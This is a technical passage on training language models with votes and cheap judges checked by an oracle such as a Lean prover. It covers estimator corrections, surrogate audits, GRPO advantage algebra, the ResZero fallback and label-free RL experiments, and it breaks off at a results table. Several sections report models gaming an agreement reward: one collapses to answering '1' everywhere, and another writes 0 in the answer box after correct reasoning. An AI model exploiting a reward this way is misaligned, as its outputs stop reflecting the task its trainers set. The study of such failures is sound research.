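
The second term measures the judge's average error and removes it.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right. The judge labels 10,000 answers, and the oracle and the judge both label 100 others. With the 100 oracle labels alone, the variance of the estimated share of right answers is 0.25/100 = 0.0025. Now suppose the judge is wrong about 10% of all answers, half of them wrong answers that it passes and half right answers that it fails. The first term has a variance of 0.25/10,000 = 0.000025. In the second term, y − f is +1 for 5% of answers, −1 for 5% and 0 for the rest, so the term's variance is 0.10/100 = 0.001. The total is 0.001025. The next table compares this judge with others and converts each variance into the number of oracle labels needed for the same precision without a judge.

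| Judge | Judge's average alone | Variance after correction | Equivalent oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | 0.0025 | 100 |
| Wrong on 10%, evenly in both directions | 0.50 | 0.001025 | 244 |
| Wrong on 5%, evenly in both directions | 0.50 | 0.000525 | 476 |
| Wrong on 10%, always too lenient | 0.60 | 0.000924 | 271 |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.005025 | 50 |

The second judge is the better choice if "5% errors each way" means that it fails 5% of right answers and passes 5% of wrong ones. Each kind of error then affects only 2.5% of all answers.

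Without a correction, the lenient judge would be the most dangerous one. Its average of 0.60 is wrong by ten percentage points, yet its standard error is only half a point. *Prediction-Powered Inference* found the same problem on real data, where the confidence interval from uncorrected predictions missed the true value in every application. After the correction, leniency does no harm, because the oracle sample measures it. Error that differs unpredictably from one answer to the next still raises the variance.

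A judge that flips a coin, however, makes the estimate worse than using no judge. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge's contribution a weight λ chosen from the data. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only oracle labels, and at λ = 1 it is the formula above. For the coin flip, the best weight is 0, which brings the variance back to 0.0025. For the judge in the worked example, the best weight is about 0.79, which lowers the variance slightly, to 0.00092. The paper reports that the tuned estimate is essentially never worse than either extreme.

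The corrected average does not show which of the 10,000 answers the judge got wrong. This limits its use in training, where each answer needs its own reward. *PERRY* (2025) applies the approach to reinforcement learning, but for evaluating a policy. Its method differs from the original because it must generate the synthetic trajectories as well as label them with returns.

The correction can be written for a single reward, though. The oracle checks each rollout with probability s. An unchecked rollout earns the judge's verdict f, and a checked one earns f + (y − f)/s, where y is the oracle's verdict. The average reward is then y, even when the judge is wrong. With s = 0.1, a wrong answer that the judge passes earns +1 nine times out of ten and −9 one time in ten, which averages to 0. When the judge is right, the reward is always y, so a good judge would add almost no noise, while a poor one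 would cause large swings in training.

This reward breaks the propose-only rule, because the judge alone determines the reward of most rollouts, and its errors cancel only on average over many rollouts. With GRPO, the errors do not cancel exactly even on average, because the occasional −9 increases the standard deviation in the advantage formula.

### The coverage condition

These corrections work only if the system can reach everything the target distribution covers. In delayed acceptance, the walk must be able to reach every region where π is above zero, and π̂ must be above zero there too. If π̂(y) = 0, stage one always rejects y, so y never reaches stage two, where the mistake could be corrected. In prediction-powered inference, the oracle's sample must represent the whole population, so every answer must have some chance of being checked.

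Speculative decoding meets the condition in another way. The draft model may give a token zero probability, because the large model can still supply that token when a draft is rejected. If the large model's distribution over two tokens is p = (0.6, 0.4) and the draft model's is q = (1, 0), the system keeps 60% of the drafts and replaces the other 40% with the second token, so the output still follows p.

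A pipeline that sends only the top-voted answer to the oracle breaks the condition, because the minority answers in a group have no chance of being checked. If the model answers the same problem again, a minority answer may win the vote by chance, but an answer the model rarely gives almost never will.

The answers that the oracle confirms therefore come disproportionately from problems on which the model's most common answer was already right. Training on them strengthens the model's existing abilities more than it adds new ones.

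Random nomination would restore coverage. The pipeline could send 1152 to the oracle with probability 0.9 and each of the other two answers with probability 0.05. To estimate how many right answers the group contains, it would count a confirmed 864 as 1/0.05 = 20 right answers. The estimate is noisy, and the method uses some oracle calls on unlikely answers. Random oracle checks inside an online policy use the same principle.

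### When a surrogate may replace the oracle

All the designs so far keep calling the oracle. A system would save more by establishing once that a surrogate is good enough and then relying on it. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, analyse this option for searches in chemistry, materials science and machine learning. In their model, every candidate has a true value that only the oracle reveals. The system draws a pool of N candidates and selects the *champion*, the one with the highest surrogate score. The system's *regret* is the best true value in the pool minus the champion's true value.

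They start with a form of the propose-only rule in which only oracle evaluations may support a certified conclusion. They prove that under this rule a bad surrogate can waste oracle calls but cannot raise the chance of a false certificate above a chosen limit, even if an adversary designed the surrogate.

They also construct a case without the rule, in which two candidates are worth 0 and B and the surrogate swaps their values. The system records each prediction as if it were a measurement, so its confidence intervals shrink every time the surrogate repeats a prediction. It eventually certifies the worthless candidate without ever calling the oracle. This result does not rule out prediction-powered inference, which uses predictions only together with an oracle-based correction.

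#### Order matters more than accuracy

Ma and Zhao prove that a surrogate's choice is within ε of the best candidate in every possible pool if and only if the surrogate never reverses the order of two candidates whose true values differ by more than ε. If it does reverse such a pair, its regret exceeds ε on the pool containing just those two candidates. Conversely, if its choice from some pool were more than ε below the best candidate, it would have had to reverse the order of those two.

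Standard measures of accuracy do not capture whether a surrogate selects the best candidate. R² is the share of the variation in true values that the predictions explain, and 1 is a perfect score. Suppose a surrogate scores 10,000 candidates, half worth 1 and half worth 0, and its only error is to score one worthless candidate at 1.1. Its R² is 0.9995, but it selects the worthless candidate. A surrogate that multiplies every true value by ten always selects correctly, but its R² is −161 for two candidates worth 0 and 1.

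If the true value is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the criterion with ε below 1 requires every right answer to score above every wrong one. A vote fails this test whenever a wrong answer gets at least as many votes as a right one.

Checking the criterion one decision at a time saves nothing. Suppose each oracle call returns the true value plus normal noise with standard deviation σ, and the surrogate has correctly ranked x above y, whose true values differ by Δ. Ma and Zhao consider any procedure that certifies this ranking at least half the time, and that certifies a ranking wrong by more than ε with probability at most δ. The expected number of calls is at least

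2σ²(1 − 2δ)² / (Δ + ε)²

With σ = 1, Δ = 0.1, ε = 0 and δ = 0.05, that is 162 calls. Deciding between x and y with the oracle alone also takes a number of calls that grows as σ²/Δ². When ε is no larger than about Δ, the two call counts are the same up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, so consulting the surrogate gives no real advantage. An audit is worthwhile only if its result is reused for many later decisions.

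#### Why random audits miss the errors that matter

The obvious audit is to check random candidates with the oracle and count how many the surrogate has badly overrated. If that share is p, the highest-scoring candidate in a pool of N can be overrated with a probability of up to 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is 63% for p = 1% and N = 100. The worst case occurs when the overrated candidates also have the highest scores, because then a single one in the pool is enough to make the top candidate an overrated one.

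Selection inflates the champion's score even when the surrogate's errors average zero. Suppose that 100 candidates are equally good and that the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The champion's score is then about 2.5 standard deviations too high on average, because the system picks the candidate with the largest upward error. Ma and Zhao show that this overestimate can grow in proportion to √ln N.

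They propose auditing the selection process itself. The auditor repeatedly draws a pool of N candidates, uses the surrogate to choose the champion, and checks only that champion with the oracle. To guarantee that at most a share ρ of champions is overrated, a random audit needs on the order of N/ρ oracle calls. A champion audit needs on the order of (1/ρ) · ln(1/δ) calls, regardless of pool size, where δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee is wrong. The table gives approximate numbers of calls for N = 100 and δ = 5%, assuming the audit finds no failures.

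| Guarantee | What the oracle checks | At most 10% failures | At most 1% failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champion is not badly overrated | Random candidates | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Champion is not badly overrated | Champions | 30 | 300 |
| Champion is close to the best in its pool | A champion and a fresh candidate | 6,000 | 60,000 |

The last row gives a stronger guarantee, for which the advantage disappears. Each round uses two calls to compare the champion of one pool with a newly drawn candidate. Ma and Zhao prove that, in the worst case, every audit needs at least on the order of N/ρ calls to guarantee low regret. The oracle can detect an overrated champion by checking it once, but an underrated candidate may be anywhere among the losers.

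The regret audit can also be too strict. A fresh candidate sometimes beats an earlier champion because it is better than anything in the champion's pool, and the audit counts this against the surrogate. On one simulated problem with many near-ties, even a perfect surrogate would have failed the audit.

#### Evidence from searches with known answers

Ma and Zhao tested the theory on three searches for which they knew the true value of every candidate: 1,152 settings for one learning algorithm, 576 for another, and 15,625 neural-network designs from a public benchmark. On the second search, they fitted the same type of linear surrogate twice. In random audits, the two versions overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of candidates. With pools of 1,000, the first version's champion was never overrated, while the second's always was. Random audits can also be too pessimistic. On the first search, a cautious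 surrogate overrated 4.8% of candidates. That is far too many to pass a random audit for a 1% failure rate with pools of 100, but none of its champions was overrated.

Ma and Zhao compared how well different measures predicted regret across 432 fitted surrogates. The rank correlation between regret and the champion-versus-fresh-candidate statistic was 0.80 to 0.94 with 120 audit rounds. For R², it fell as low as 0.33 on the neural-network designs. Part of this advantage is built in, since the statistic comes from simulating the selection it is meant to predict. In practice, the useful result is that 120 rounds are enough to obtain the advantage. All three searches concern machine-learning settings, and they had not released their experiment code when the preprint appeared, so the size of the effect in chemistry or mathematics is still unknown.

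How many oracle calls an audited surrogate can save depends on the goal. If the goal is to certify the best item on a fixed list, and oracle results for some items give no information about the others, the oracle must evaluate every item and the surrogate saves nothing. The savings can be large if any sufficiently good candidate will do and new candidates take no effort to generate. For example, random search needs about 100 oracle calls to find a neural-network design in the top 1%. When a surrogate picked the best of every 100 designs, about a quarter of its picks were in the top 1%, so about four calls were enough. Over a campaign of 100 designs, the surrogate reduced the number of oracle calls by a factor of 14, including the calls used to train and audit it. A better search method using only the oracle would narrow that gap.

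An audit applies to one trained surrogate and one source of candidates. It is no longer valid once the surrogate is retrained, and its guarantee weakens if the source changes. If the candidate distribution shifts by β (the maximum change in the probability of any event), the upper bound on the failure rate can rise by as much as Nβ, where N is the number of answers in a group. For groups of eight, a 1% shift can therefore add eight percentage points.

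This is a serious obstacle in reinforcement learning, where the model being trained generates the candidates and changes with every update. Ma and Zhao's results cover choosing among a fixed set of finished policies, provided that real episodes determine the certified result. They do not show how to certify a single training update, after which an error the system has trusted can affect all later decisions.

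## Theory: what credit to give when the oracle cannot decide

Training needs a reward for every rollout, even when the oracle returns no verdict. Suppose that in the opening example, five solutions end in 1152, two in 864 and one in 1296, and all sixteen attempts to prove 1152 fail. The pipeline must still assign a reward to each of the eight solutions.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses coverage and the error rate on accepted cases to describe a checker that may decline to decide. If declined cases pass to another decision maker, the output of the whole system is what matters. At the start of Chen and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B run, the rule for inconclusive cases handles 47% of proposals, so its quality matters nearly as much as the oracle's.

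### What a missing proof shows

A failed proof search is evidence against an answer but doesn't refute it. At the start of the run, 13% of unproved proposals (61 of every 470) are right, compared with 51% of all proposals. This evidence weakens as the model improves. At the last checkpoint, 67.9% of plurality answers are right, and the search finds a proof for 70.7%. If the pipeline's precision is still 84.5%, about 28% of the unproved answers are right.

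Some failures give no information about the answer. The translator that Chen and colleagues use produced a valid Lean statement for 95.4% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test set, but for only 66.7% of those in AIME 2025, a harder competition. Without a valid translation the prover never starts, so right and wrong answers alike go unproved. It helps to know why a check failed. The test setup in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) retries transient infrastructure failures but counts unparseable outputs as unsuccessful.

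A reward that depends only on the checker's verdict cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones when both fail the check. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) makes this point about models that claim to have a proof. The checker rejects both a faulty proof of a true claim and a bluff about a false one, so both must receive the same reward. Rewarding them differently requires the right answer or some other signal.

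*VeriLogic* (2026) trains a model on logic problems whose answer may be "unknown". It does not treat the absence of both a proof and a disproof as confirmation of that answer. An "unknown" verdict gets credit for matching the answer key and for consistency with the final answer, but none from verification. *JURY-RL* has no answer key, so its only signal besides verification is the vote.

### Rewarding the plurality anyway

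The pipeline could reward the five votes for 1152 as if the proof had succeeded. TTRL, a 2025 method for training on unlabelled test questions, rewards the majority answer on every question because it has no oracle. According to *Timbre* (2026), several later variants keep the majority vote as the label and change the sampling or the optimisation. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), Li, Shan and colleagues have the model check its own leading candidates when agreement is low. When agreement is medium or high, they reward the plurality answer without a check.

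GRPO turns this reward into advantages as follows. Let v be the plurality answer's share of the votes. A share v of the rollouts earns 1 and the rest earn 0, so the mean is v and the standard deviation is √(v(1 − v)). Ignoring the tiny constant ε, the advantages are

- (1 − v) / √(v(1 − v)) = +√((1 − v)/v) for each supporter,
- −v / √(v(1 − v)) = −√(v/(1 − v)) for each dissenter.

Chen and colleagues point out that the dissenter's penalty diverges as v approaches 1, and blame this for *entropy collapse*, in which the model ends up giving one answer almost every time. But in a group of G rollouts, v cannot exceed (G − 1)/G while any rollout dissents, so the penalty is at most √(G − 1), or 2.65 for a group of eight.

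The combined penalty on all dissenters is G√(v(1 − v)). For G = 8, it peaks at 4 when half the rollouts dissent and falls to 2.65 when only one does. The pressure towards consensus therefore weakens as the consensus grows, but it never reverses, which is enough to explain a collapse.

The vote may also reward a wrong answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two errors. The most common answer in a sample may differ from the answer the model gives most often overall, or the model's most common answer may itself be wrong. More rollouts make the first error less likely but cannot correct the second.

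### Treating the answer as wrong

When the rollouts are proofs, it is reasonable to treat a failed one as wrong. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) gives one reward to proofs that compile and another to proofs that do not. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) applies a similar standard to the steps of an argument. A step passes only if an automatic solver shows that it follows from the steps and premises it cites, so it remains unverified if the solver reaches no result.

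A "wrong" verdict is harder to turn into a reward when the whole group gets a single verdict. GRPO uses only reward differences within the group, so giving all eight rollouts −1 has no more effect than giving them all 0. Lowering the reward only for the answer 1152 creates a difference, but it also gives 864 and 1296 a positive advantage.

*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by applying the penalty after normalisation. When the largest vote count falls below a threshold, the method sets every reward to 0 and subtracts a fixed amount δ from every advantage. This makes all the sampled answers less likely and shifts the model towards answers it did not sample. Subtracting the same penalty from every reward would have no effect, because normalisation subtracts the mean.

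A middle value for undecided answers does not help either, because under GRPO a reward is neutral only if it equals the group's mean. *TIAR* (2026) describes such a scheme, TruthRL, which gives a model +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Suppose a pipeline used these values for its oracle's verdicts, with 0 for the undecided answer 1152 and −1 for the refuted answers 864 and 1296. Each vote for 1152 would then get an advantage of +0.77 and each other vote −1.29, the same as if the proof had succeeded.

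Training can also penalize the checker. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains a judge of computer-use agents and gives it the lowest reward when it fails to reach a verdict. This encourages the judge to decide within its budget, but it does not specify what reward the agent should get while there is no verdict.

### Giving no signal

If every rollout in a group gets 0, only the penalty for drifting from the reference model still affects the update. Skipping the group removes that penalty too. Li and colleagues skip a problem when agreement is low and none of the leading candidates passes the model's check. Skipping a problem can also make room for another, as in *DAPO*.

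A similar choice arises when a rollout reaches the length limit before it gives an answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that penalising such rollouts adds noise to the reward. Leaving them out of the update helps when the length limit is short, but not when it is long.

Neither zero reward nor skipping can reinforce an error in an inconclusive group. But training then relies on the problems the prover can handle, and harder problems contribute little until the model or the prover improves.

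### More attempts or a second checker

A pipeline can also retry with a larger budget. On MATH500, Chen and colleagues found that sixteen proof attempts certified 87.6% of the correct answers in 324 seconds, while sixty-four attempts certified 91.1% in 656 seconds. The extra attempts recovered about 28% of the correct answers that the first sixteen had missed.

In training, most of the extra attempts would go to wrong answers. If the same 28% applied to the 61 right but unproved answers in every 1,000 proposals, the prover would recover about 17 of them. The remaining 450 or so proposals would use 48 further attempts each, or roughly 1,300 attempts for each recovered answer.

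Setting the time limit very low is also a mistake. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) compared limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds for checking a proof. Five seconds gave the worst results, because even fairly simple proofs often ran over. Fifteen seconds gave the best balance, and 30 seconds sometimes did worse than 10 or 15. A longer limit did help, however, in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026). A prover trained with a 60-second limit solved 62.4% of test problems on the first try, compared with 59.8% for a 13-second limit, but each training step took about 1,050 seconds instead of 720.

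A second checker can assess answers when the oracle cannot decide. TinyV, which Gupta and Joshi cover in their survey, uses a small language model to recheck an answer only when a rule-based checker has rejected it. This raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points and time per step by 6%, but nobody has reported how many wrong answers the small model accepts. In *VeriGate* (2026), a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps, sets the advantages when every rollout in a group has failed verification. Both designs break the propose-only rule by using a signal other than the oracle to set the reward, but they do so only in cases that the main checker has already rejected.

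### ResZero

Chen and colleagues use the votes themselves as the second signal. Call the plurality answer's supporters M and all other rollouts the *residual* group R. ResZero gives

- r_i = α(z_i − ū) + γ to a rollout in R,
- r_i = −cα + γ to a rollout in M.

The terms have the following meanings:

- α is the plurality answer's share of the votes, |M|/G.
- z_i is the share of the *other* residual rollouts that give the same answer as rollout i.
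- ū is the average of z_i over the residual group.
- c sets the penalty on the plurality answer. It is 0.01 in the paper's experiments.
- γ = cα² is a constant that makes the rewards sum to zero.

The total is zero. The deviations z_i − ū sum to zero within R. The penalty on M totals −cα|M|, which equals −cα²G because |M| = αG, and adding γ to all G rollouts contributes +cα²G.

The zero sum adds nothing under GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean anyway. It could matter in a method that does not subtract the mean, such as one of the variants in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026). There, rewards that are positive on average raise the probability of whatever the model happened to sample. Chen and colleagues therefore present the zero sum as making ResZero portable to other training methods. But the rewards sum to zero only in the inconclusive groups. If the proof of 1152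 succeeds, for example, the rewards in that group average 0.625.

#### A worked case

The paper illustrates ResZero with eight rollouts that split 4/3/1 among answers A, B and C. The example sets c to 0.1, but the experiments used 0.01, which gives a better idea of what happened in training.

The plurality share α is 0.5. Each vote for B agrees with two of the three other residual rollouts, so its z is 2/3. The vote for C agrees with none, so its z is 0. The average ū is (3 × 2/3 + 0)/4 = 0.5, and γ is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025. The rewards are therefore

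- A: −0.01 × 0.5 + 0.0025 = −0.0025,
- B: 0.5 × (2/3 − 0.5) + 0.0025 ≈ +0.0858,
- C: 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) + 0.0025 = −0.2475.

The standard deviation is about 0.102, which gives advantages of roughly −0.02 for A, +0.84 for B and −2.42 for C. A, which just failed verification, stays almost unchanged. B, the runner-up, gains even though the oracle has never examined it, and C, the rarest answer, loses most.

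When the votes are scattered, the method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) penalises a rare answer only if the model's uncertainty was above average while writing it. This condition, which ResZero lacks, is meant to protect rare answers that may be right.

### What GRPO does to the formula

The table gives the advantages after GRPO normalises ResZero's rewards, for several splits of eight votes, with answers ordered from most common to rarest. These values follow from simple algebra that goes beyond what Chen and colleagues derive.

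| Votes | Plurality reward | ResZero, c = 0.01 | ResZero, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/3/1 | +1.00, −1.00, −1.00 | −0.02, +0.84, −2.42 | 0, +0.82, −2.45 |
| 5/2/1 | +0.77, −1.29, −1.29 | −0.03, +1.20, −2.26 | 0, +1.15, −2.31 |
| 4/2/2 | +1.00, −1.00, −1.00 | −1.00, +1.00, +1.00 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 7/1 | +0.38, −2.65 | −0.38, +2.65 | 0, 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

**Normalization cancels the factor α.** Every ResZero reward has the form α × s_i + γ, where s_i is z_i − ū for a residual rollout and −c for a plurality rollout. Subtracting the mean removes γ, and dividing by the standard deviation removes α. The vote share no longer scales the rewards explicitly, but it still affects the result through the number of plurality and residual rollouts.

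Chen and colleagues include that scaling so that the correction is strongest when the model is "most confidently wrong". Under GRPO, however, when the residual answers have equal support, the penalty on each plurality rollout shrinks as the majority grows, from 1.00 at 4/2/2 to 0.38 at 7/1. The scaling would work in Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, but the fallback would be very weak. In a 7/1 group, the single minority answer would get an advantage of about 0.008, compared with 0.875 for a lone answer that the oracle had confirmed.

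**When the residual answers have equal support, ResZero is plurality reward with the sign reversed.** Every z_i then equals ū, so each residual rollout gets a reward of γ and each plurality rollout gets γ − cα. GRPO rescales the difference of cα, so c drops out as long as it is positive and large enough for ε not to matter. In a 7/1 group, the seven plurality rollouts each get an advantage of −0.38 and the one residual rollout gets +2.65, the same advantage GRPO gives a single proved answer in a group of eight.

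This makes ResZero sensitive to small changes in the vote. If one rollout moves from B to C, a 4/3/1 split among A, B and C becomes 4/2/2. A still has four votes, but its advantage drops from −0.02 to −1.00, while C's rises from −2.42 to +1.00.

**A unanimous group gets no signal.** Here α = 1, so each reward is −c + c = 0. ResZero therefore does nothing to correct the strongest form of false consensus, in which all eight rollouts agree on a wrong answer.

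The paper also claims that ResZero with c = 0 is effectively zero reward. The last column of the table shows that this holds only when the residual answers have equal support. Otherwise, the runner-up still gains and the rarest answer still loses, by almost the same amounts as at c = 0.01. If training with c = 0 differs from training with c = 0.01, as the paper reports, the difference must come mainly from groups with equal residual support.

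### ResZero and the propose-only rule

Chen and colleagues designed ResZero to give training a gradient even when nothing is proved, without reinforcing a consensus that no proof supports. When c is above zero, every inconclusive group with at least two different answers produces a gradient. The plurality answer's reward is −cα(1 − α), which is never positive. This agrees with the aim in their conference abstract that votes for the plurality answer receive a positive reward only when Lean has verified it.

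The propose-only rule is stricter, since it doesn't let a cheap signal reward any answer. The runner-up's +0.84 breaks this rule because it comes from votes alone. GRPO also gives these rewards full weight, because the squared advantages in any group with unequal rewards add up to G, whether the rewards came from a proof or a vote. Vote counts can therefore drive the model's updates in nearly half of the groups at the start of the run.

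Most of the answers that gain are wrong. At the start, 7.6% of all groups contain a right answer that lost the vote. Even if all of these groups were inconclusive, they would make up 16% of the inconclusive ones. This upper bound peaks at 23% at the third of the five checkpoints and is 18% at the last. Rewarding the plurality would reinforce a right answer in 13% of inconclusive groups at the start and, on the estimate above, about 28% at the end. ResZero is therefore hardly better than the vote at picking right answers, and it is probably worse late in training.

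Any benefit is more likely to come from keeping the votes spread out. If 864 gains while 1152 stays the same, 864 may win the next vote and go to the prover for the first time. ResZero then indirectly nominates other answers, which restores some of the coverage lost by checking only the top one. A wrong runner-up should not gain for long, because once it leads, a failed proof stops its gains.

The same process works against right answers that the prover cannot prove. If the past verdicts that the pipeline stores include failures, 1152 would fail again each time the model proposes it. With the 5/2/1 split, every such failure gives the wrong answer 864 an advantage of +1.20. ResZero therefore gives 864 a false positive reward, although Chen and colleagues call failed translations conservative errors because they lead to ResZero and not to a false positive reward. Zero reward would be conservative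 in their sense, but it would lose the gradient, and in their comparison of fallbacks it did worse on average than ResZero.

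## Training experiments: votes alone and votes checked by proof

In theory, rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority answer makes its answers more uniform, whether or not they become more accurate. Several groups have trained models on votes alone. Their results show how well this method can work and provide a baseline for proof checks.

### Early gains from votes

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on a test's questions without the answers, then graded them on the same test. The model wrote 64 solutions to each question, and the most common answer served as the label. The researchers then used GRPO to train the model on 32 of the solutions, with a reward of 1 for each solution whose answer matched the label.

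Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard problems from an American school competition. Its average over four tests rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, but its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Mistral-Nemo-Instruct had solved almost none of the AIME problems before training and solved none afterward.

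A model can also become more accurate than its initial majority vote. On AMC, another school competition, the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended more than 20 points above that of its initial vote. This is possible because the labels come from new votes throughout training, so they improve as the model's answers improve.

At the start of training on AIME 2024, the label, which was the most common answer, was right for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched those an answer key would have given. When the label is wrong, a rollout that ends in a different wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of 0, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". Such rollouts were common because the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of all answers.

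The 92% overstates the quality of the training signal, though. In a group of 32 wrong rollouts where five share the most common answer, the other 27 correctly earn 0, so 84% of the rewards are right. But GRPO gives each of the five an advantage of +2.32 and each of the others −0.43, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer. With an answer key, all 32 rewards would be 0 and the group would give no signal.

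Some of the improvement probably came from learning to finish an answer. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, with responses limited to 3,072 tokens. On the easiest level, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, and the average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Before training, the model did worse on the easiest level than on level 3 (36.3%), so mathematical difficulty cannot explain most of its early failures. Accuracy on the hardest level rose less, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

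*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers two more explanations for gains of this kind. It cites studies in which models improved when trained on spurious rewards, and others in which contamination (test material in the training data) accounted for the improvement.

### How vote-trained models collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on larger sets of problems, with 32 rollouts per problem, and tested the trained models on other problems. For training on 12,000 MATH problems and on 919 older AIME problems, the vote worked about as well as the answer key. On the harder DAPO set of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as with the key, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. Its peak was about 75% of the final accuracy reached with the key. Training on MATH also collapsed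 when it ran for more than two passes through the data.

After 1,200 training steps on DAPO, the model answered every problem with 1, surrounded by incoherent text. Since all its rollouts agreed, they earned the maximum reward. The reward and the model's distance from its original version both jumped as accuracy fell. A team can measure the reward and the distance without an answer key, so a simultaneous jump is a useful warning.

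Chen and colleagues attribute collapse under vote rewards to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which imposes a growing penalty on dissenting rollouts. Shafayat and colleagues used RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts but does not divide by the standard deviation. Their models still collapsed, so a reward for agreement is enough to cause collapse without that division.

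Later experiments found the same failure with other models and subjects. Shafayat and colleagues saw it again on DAPO with Qwen3-14B-Base. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under a vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, and also reports a collapse in training. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B was trained on science questions and ended up giving 0 as its final answer regardless of the problem. In one example, it correctly worked out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then put 0 in the answer box. The reward depended only on the answer box, so training could corrupt the final answer while leaving the reasoning largely intact.

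Votes are safer when the training set is small and is also the test set. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and saw no drop in accuracy, although the model's attempts at any one problem ended up agreeing in nearly every case. They suggest that once the model agrees with itself on such a small set, the reward provides no signal, so training stops changing the model before it can learn to give one answer to all questions. This may explain why *TTRL* reported large gains without a collapse like the one on DAPO.

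Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they located with an answer key for just 1% of the DAPO problems. Accuracy on several other tests peaked at nearly the same step.
- They took all labels from votes by the original model, so that the labels could not change during training. This kept training stable and worked about as well as fresh votes did at their peak.
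- They trained only on the easiest third of DAPO. Accuracy did not collapse within three passes, even when they chose the easy problems by vote share and not by an answer key. But agreement quickly reached about 90%, which left little to learn from and may only have delayed the collapse.

It is still hard to predict which runs will fail. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* says it is unsettled when label-free training works, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* notes that there is no formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable.

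### Votes from another source

If collapse happens because the model sets its own labels, taking the labels from a different source should help. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tried two ways of doing this, with groups of eight. In version I, first published as Co-Reward, a larger model rephrases each question. The student answers both forms, and the vote on each form provides the label for the other. In version II, the labels come from a teacher, which is a slowly updated average of the student's past versions. Version III combines the two.

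The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems.

| Source of the reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2 | 26.2 | 21.1 | 4.6 |
| Answer key | 83.6 | 85.1 | 52.9 | 20.6 |
| Student's own vote | 73.4 | 64.1 | 40.8 | 9.2 |
| Vote on the rephrased question (I) | 73.8 | 75.9 | 43.8 | 10.6 |
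| Teacher's vote (II) | 77.8 | 91.9 | 48.5 | 14.3 |
| Teacher's vote on the rephrased question (III) | 79.2 | 90.5 | 49.0 | 15.1 |

Training on the student's own vote collapsed on both MATH and DAPO. Version I was stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO, while version II was stable on both. This fits the idea that collapse comes from feedback between the model and its labels. In version I, the current student still produces every label, so it can earn full reward by giving the same answer to both forms of a question. In version II, this would work only after the teacher had also started giving the same answer to both forms.

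Versions II and III beat training with the answer key on GSM8K but not on the three harder tests. Before training, the model scored 71.2% on MATH-500 but only 26.2% on GSM8K, whose word problems are much easier, so much of the GSM8K gain must come from something other than better mathematics, such as a more regular answer format.

Rephrasing the questions also adds training data. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 93.5% on GSM8K and 49.7% on AMC when Zhang and colleagues trained it on both the original and rephrased MATH questions with ordinary votes. Exchanging the labels between the two forms raised these scores only to 93.7% and 51.2%. On this model, the extra questions account for most of version I's GSM8K gain but a smaller share of its AMC gain.

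### The design of JURY-RL

*JURY-RL* still takes its vote from the current student, but gives the winning answer a positive reward only after a successful proof. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B as students, each for six passes over 7,500 MATH problems with eight rollouts per problem.

The proof pipeline uses three models with 32 billion parameters each. Goedel-Formalizer-V2 writes a formal translation, QwQ-32B compares its meaning with the original, and Goedel-Prover-V2 writes the proof. QwQ-32B is instructed to match variables, constraints, logical structure and conclusion, and to ignore whether the answer is right.

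Comparing meanings is the least precise of these steps. On MATH-500, 87.7% of the translations that QwQ-32B approved were faithful. On two outside benchmarks, the figures were 80.1% and 82.1%. However, an unfaithful translation does not always let a wrong answer through.

Chen and colleagues call the method "label-free" because nobody supplies answers to the training problems. But the students still benefit from outside knowledge, since the verifier's models are 5 to 19 times their size. A useful comparison is therefore a baseline that uses a 72-billion-parameter model's answers (from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) as the answer key.

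### Main results

The next table gives average scores over nine tests: five in mathematics, two in coding, one in following instructions and one in general knowledge.

| Source of the reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.95 | 28.01 | 29.48 |
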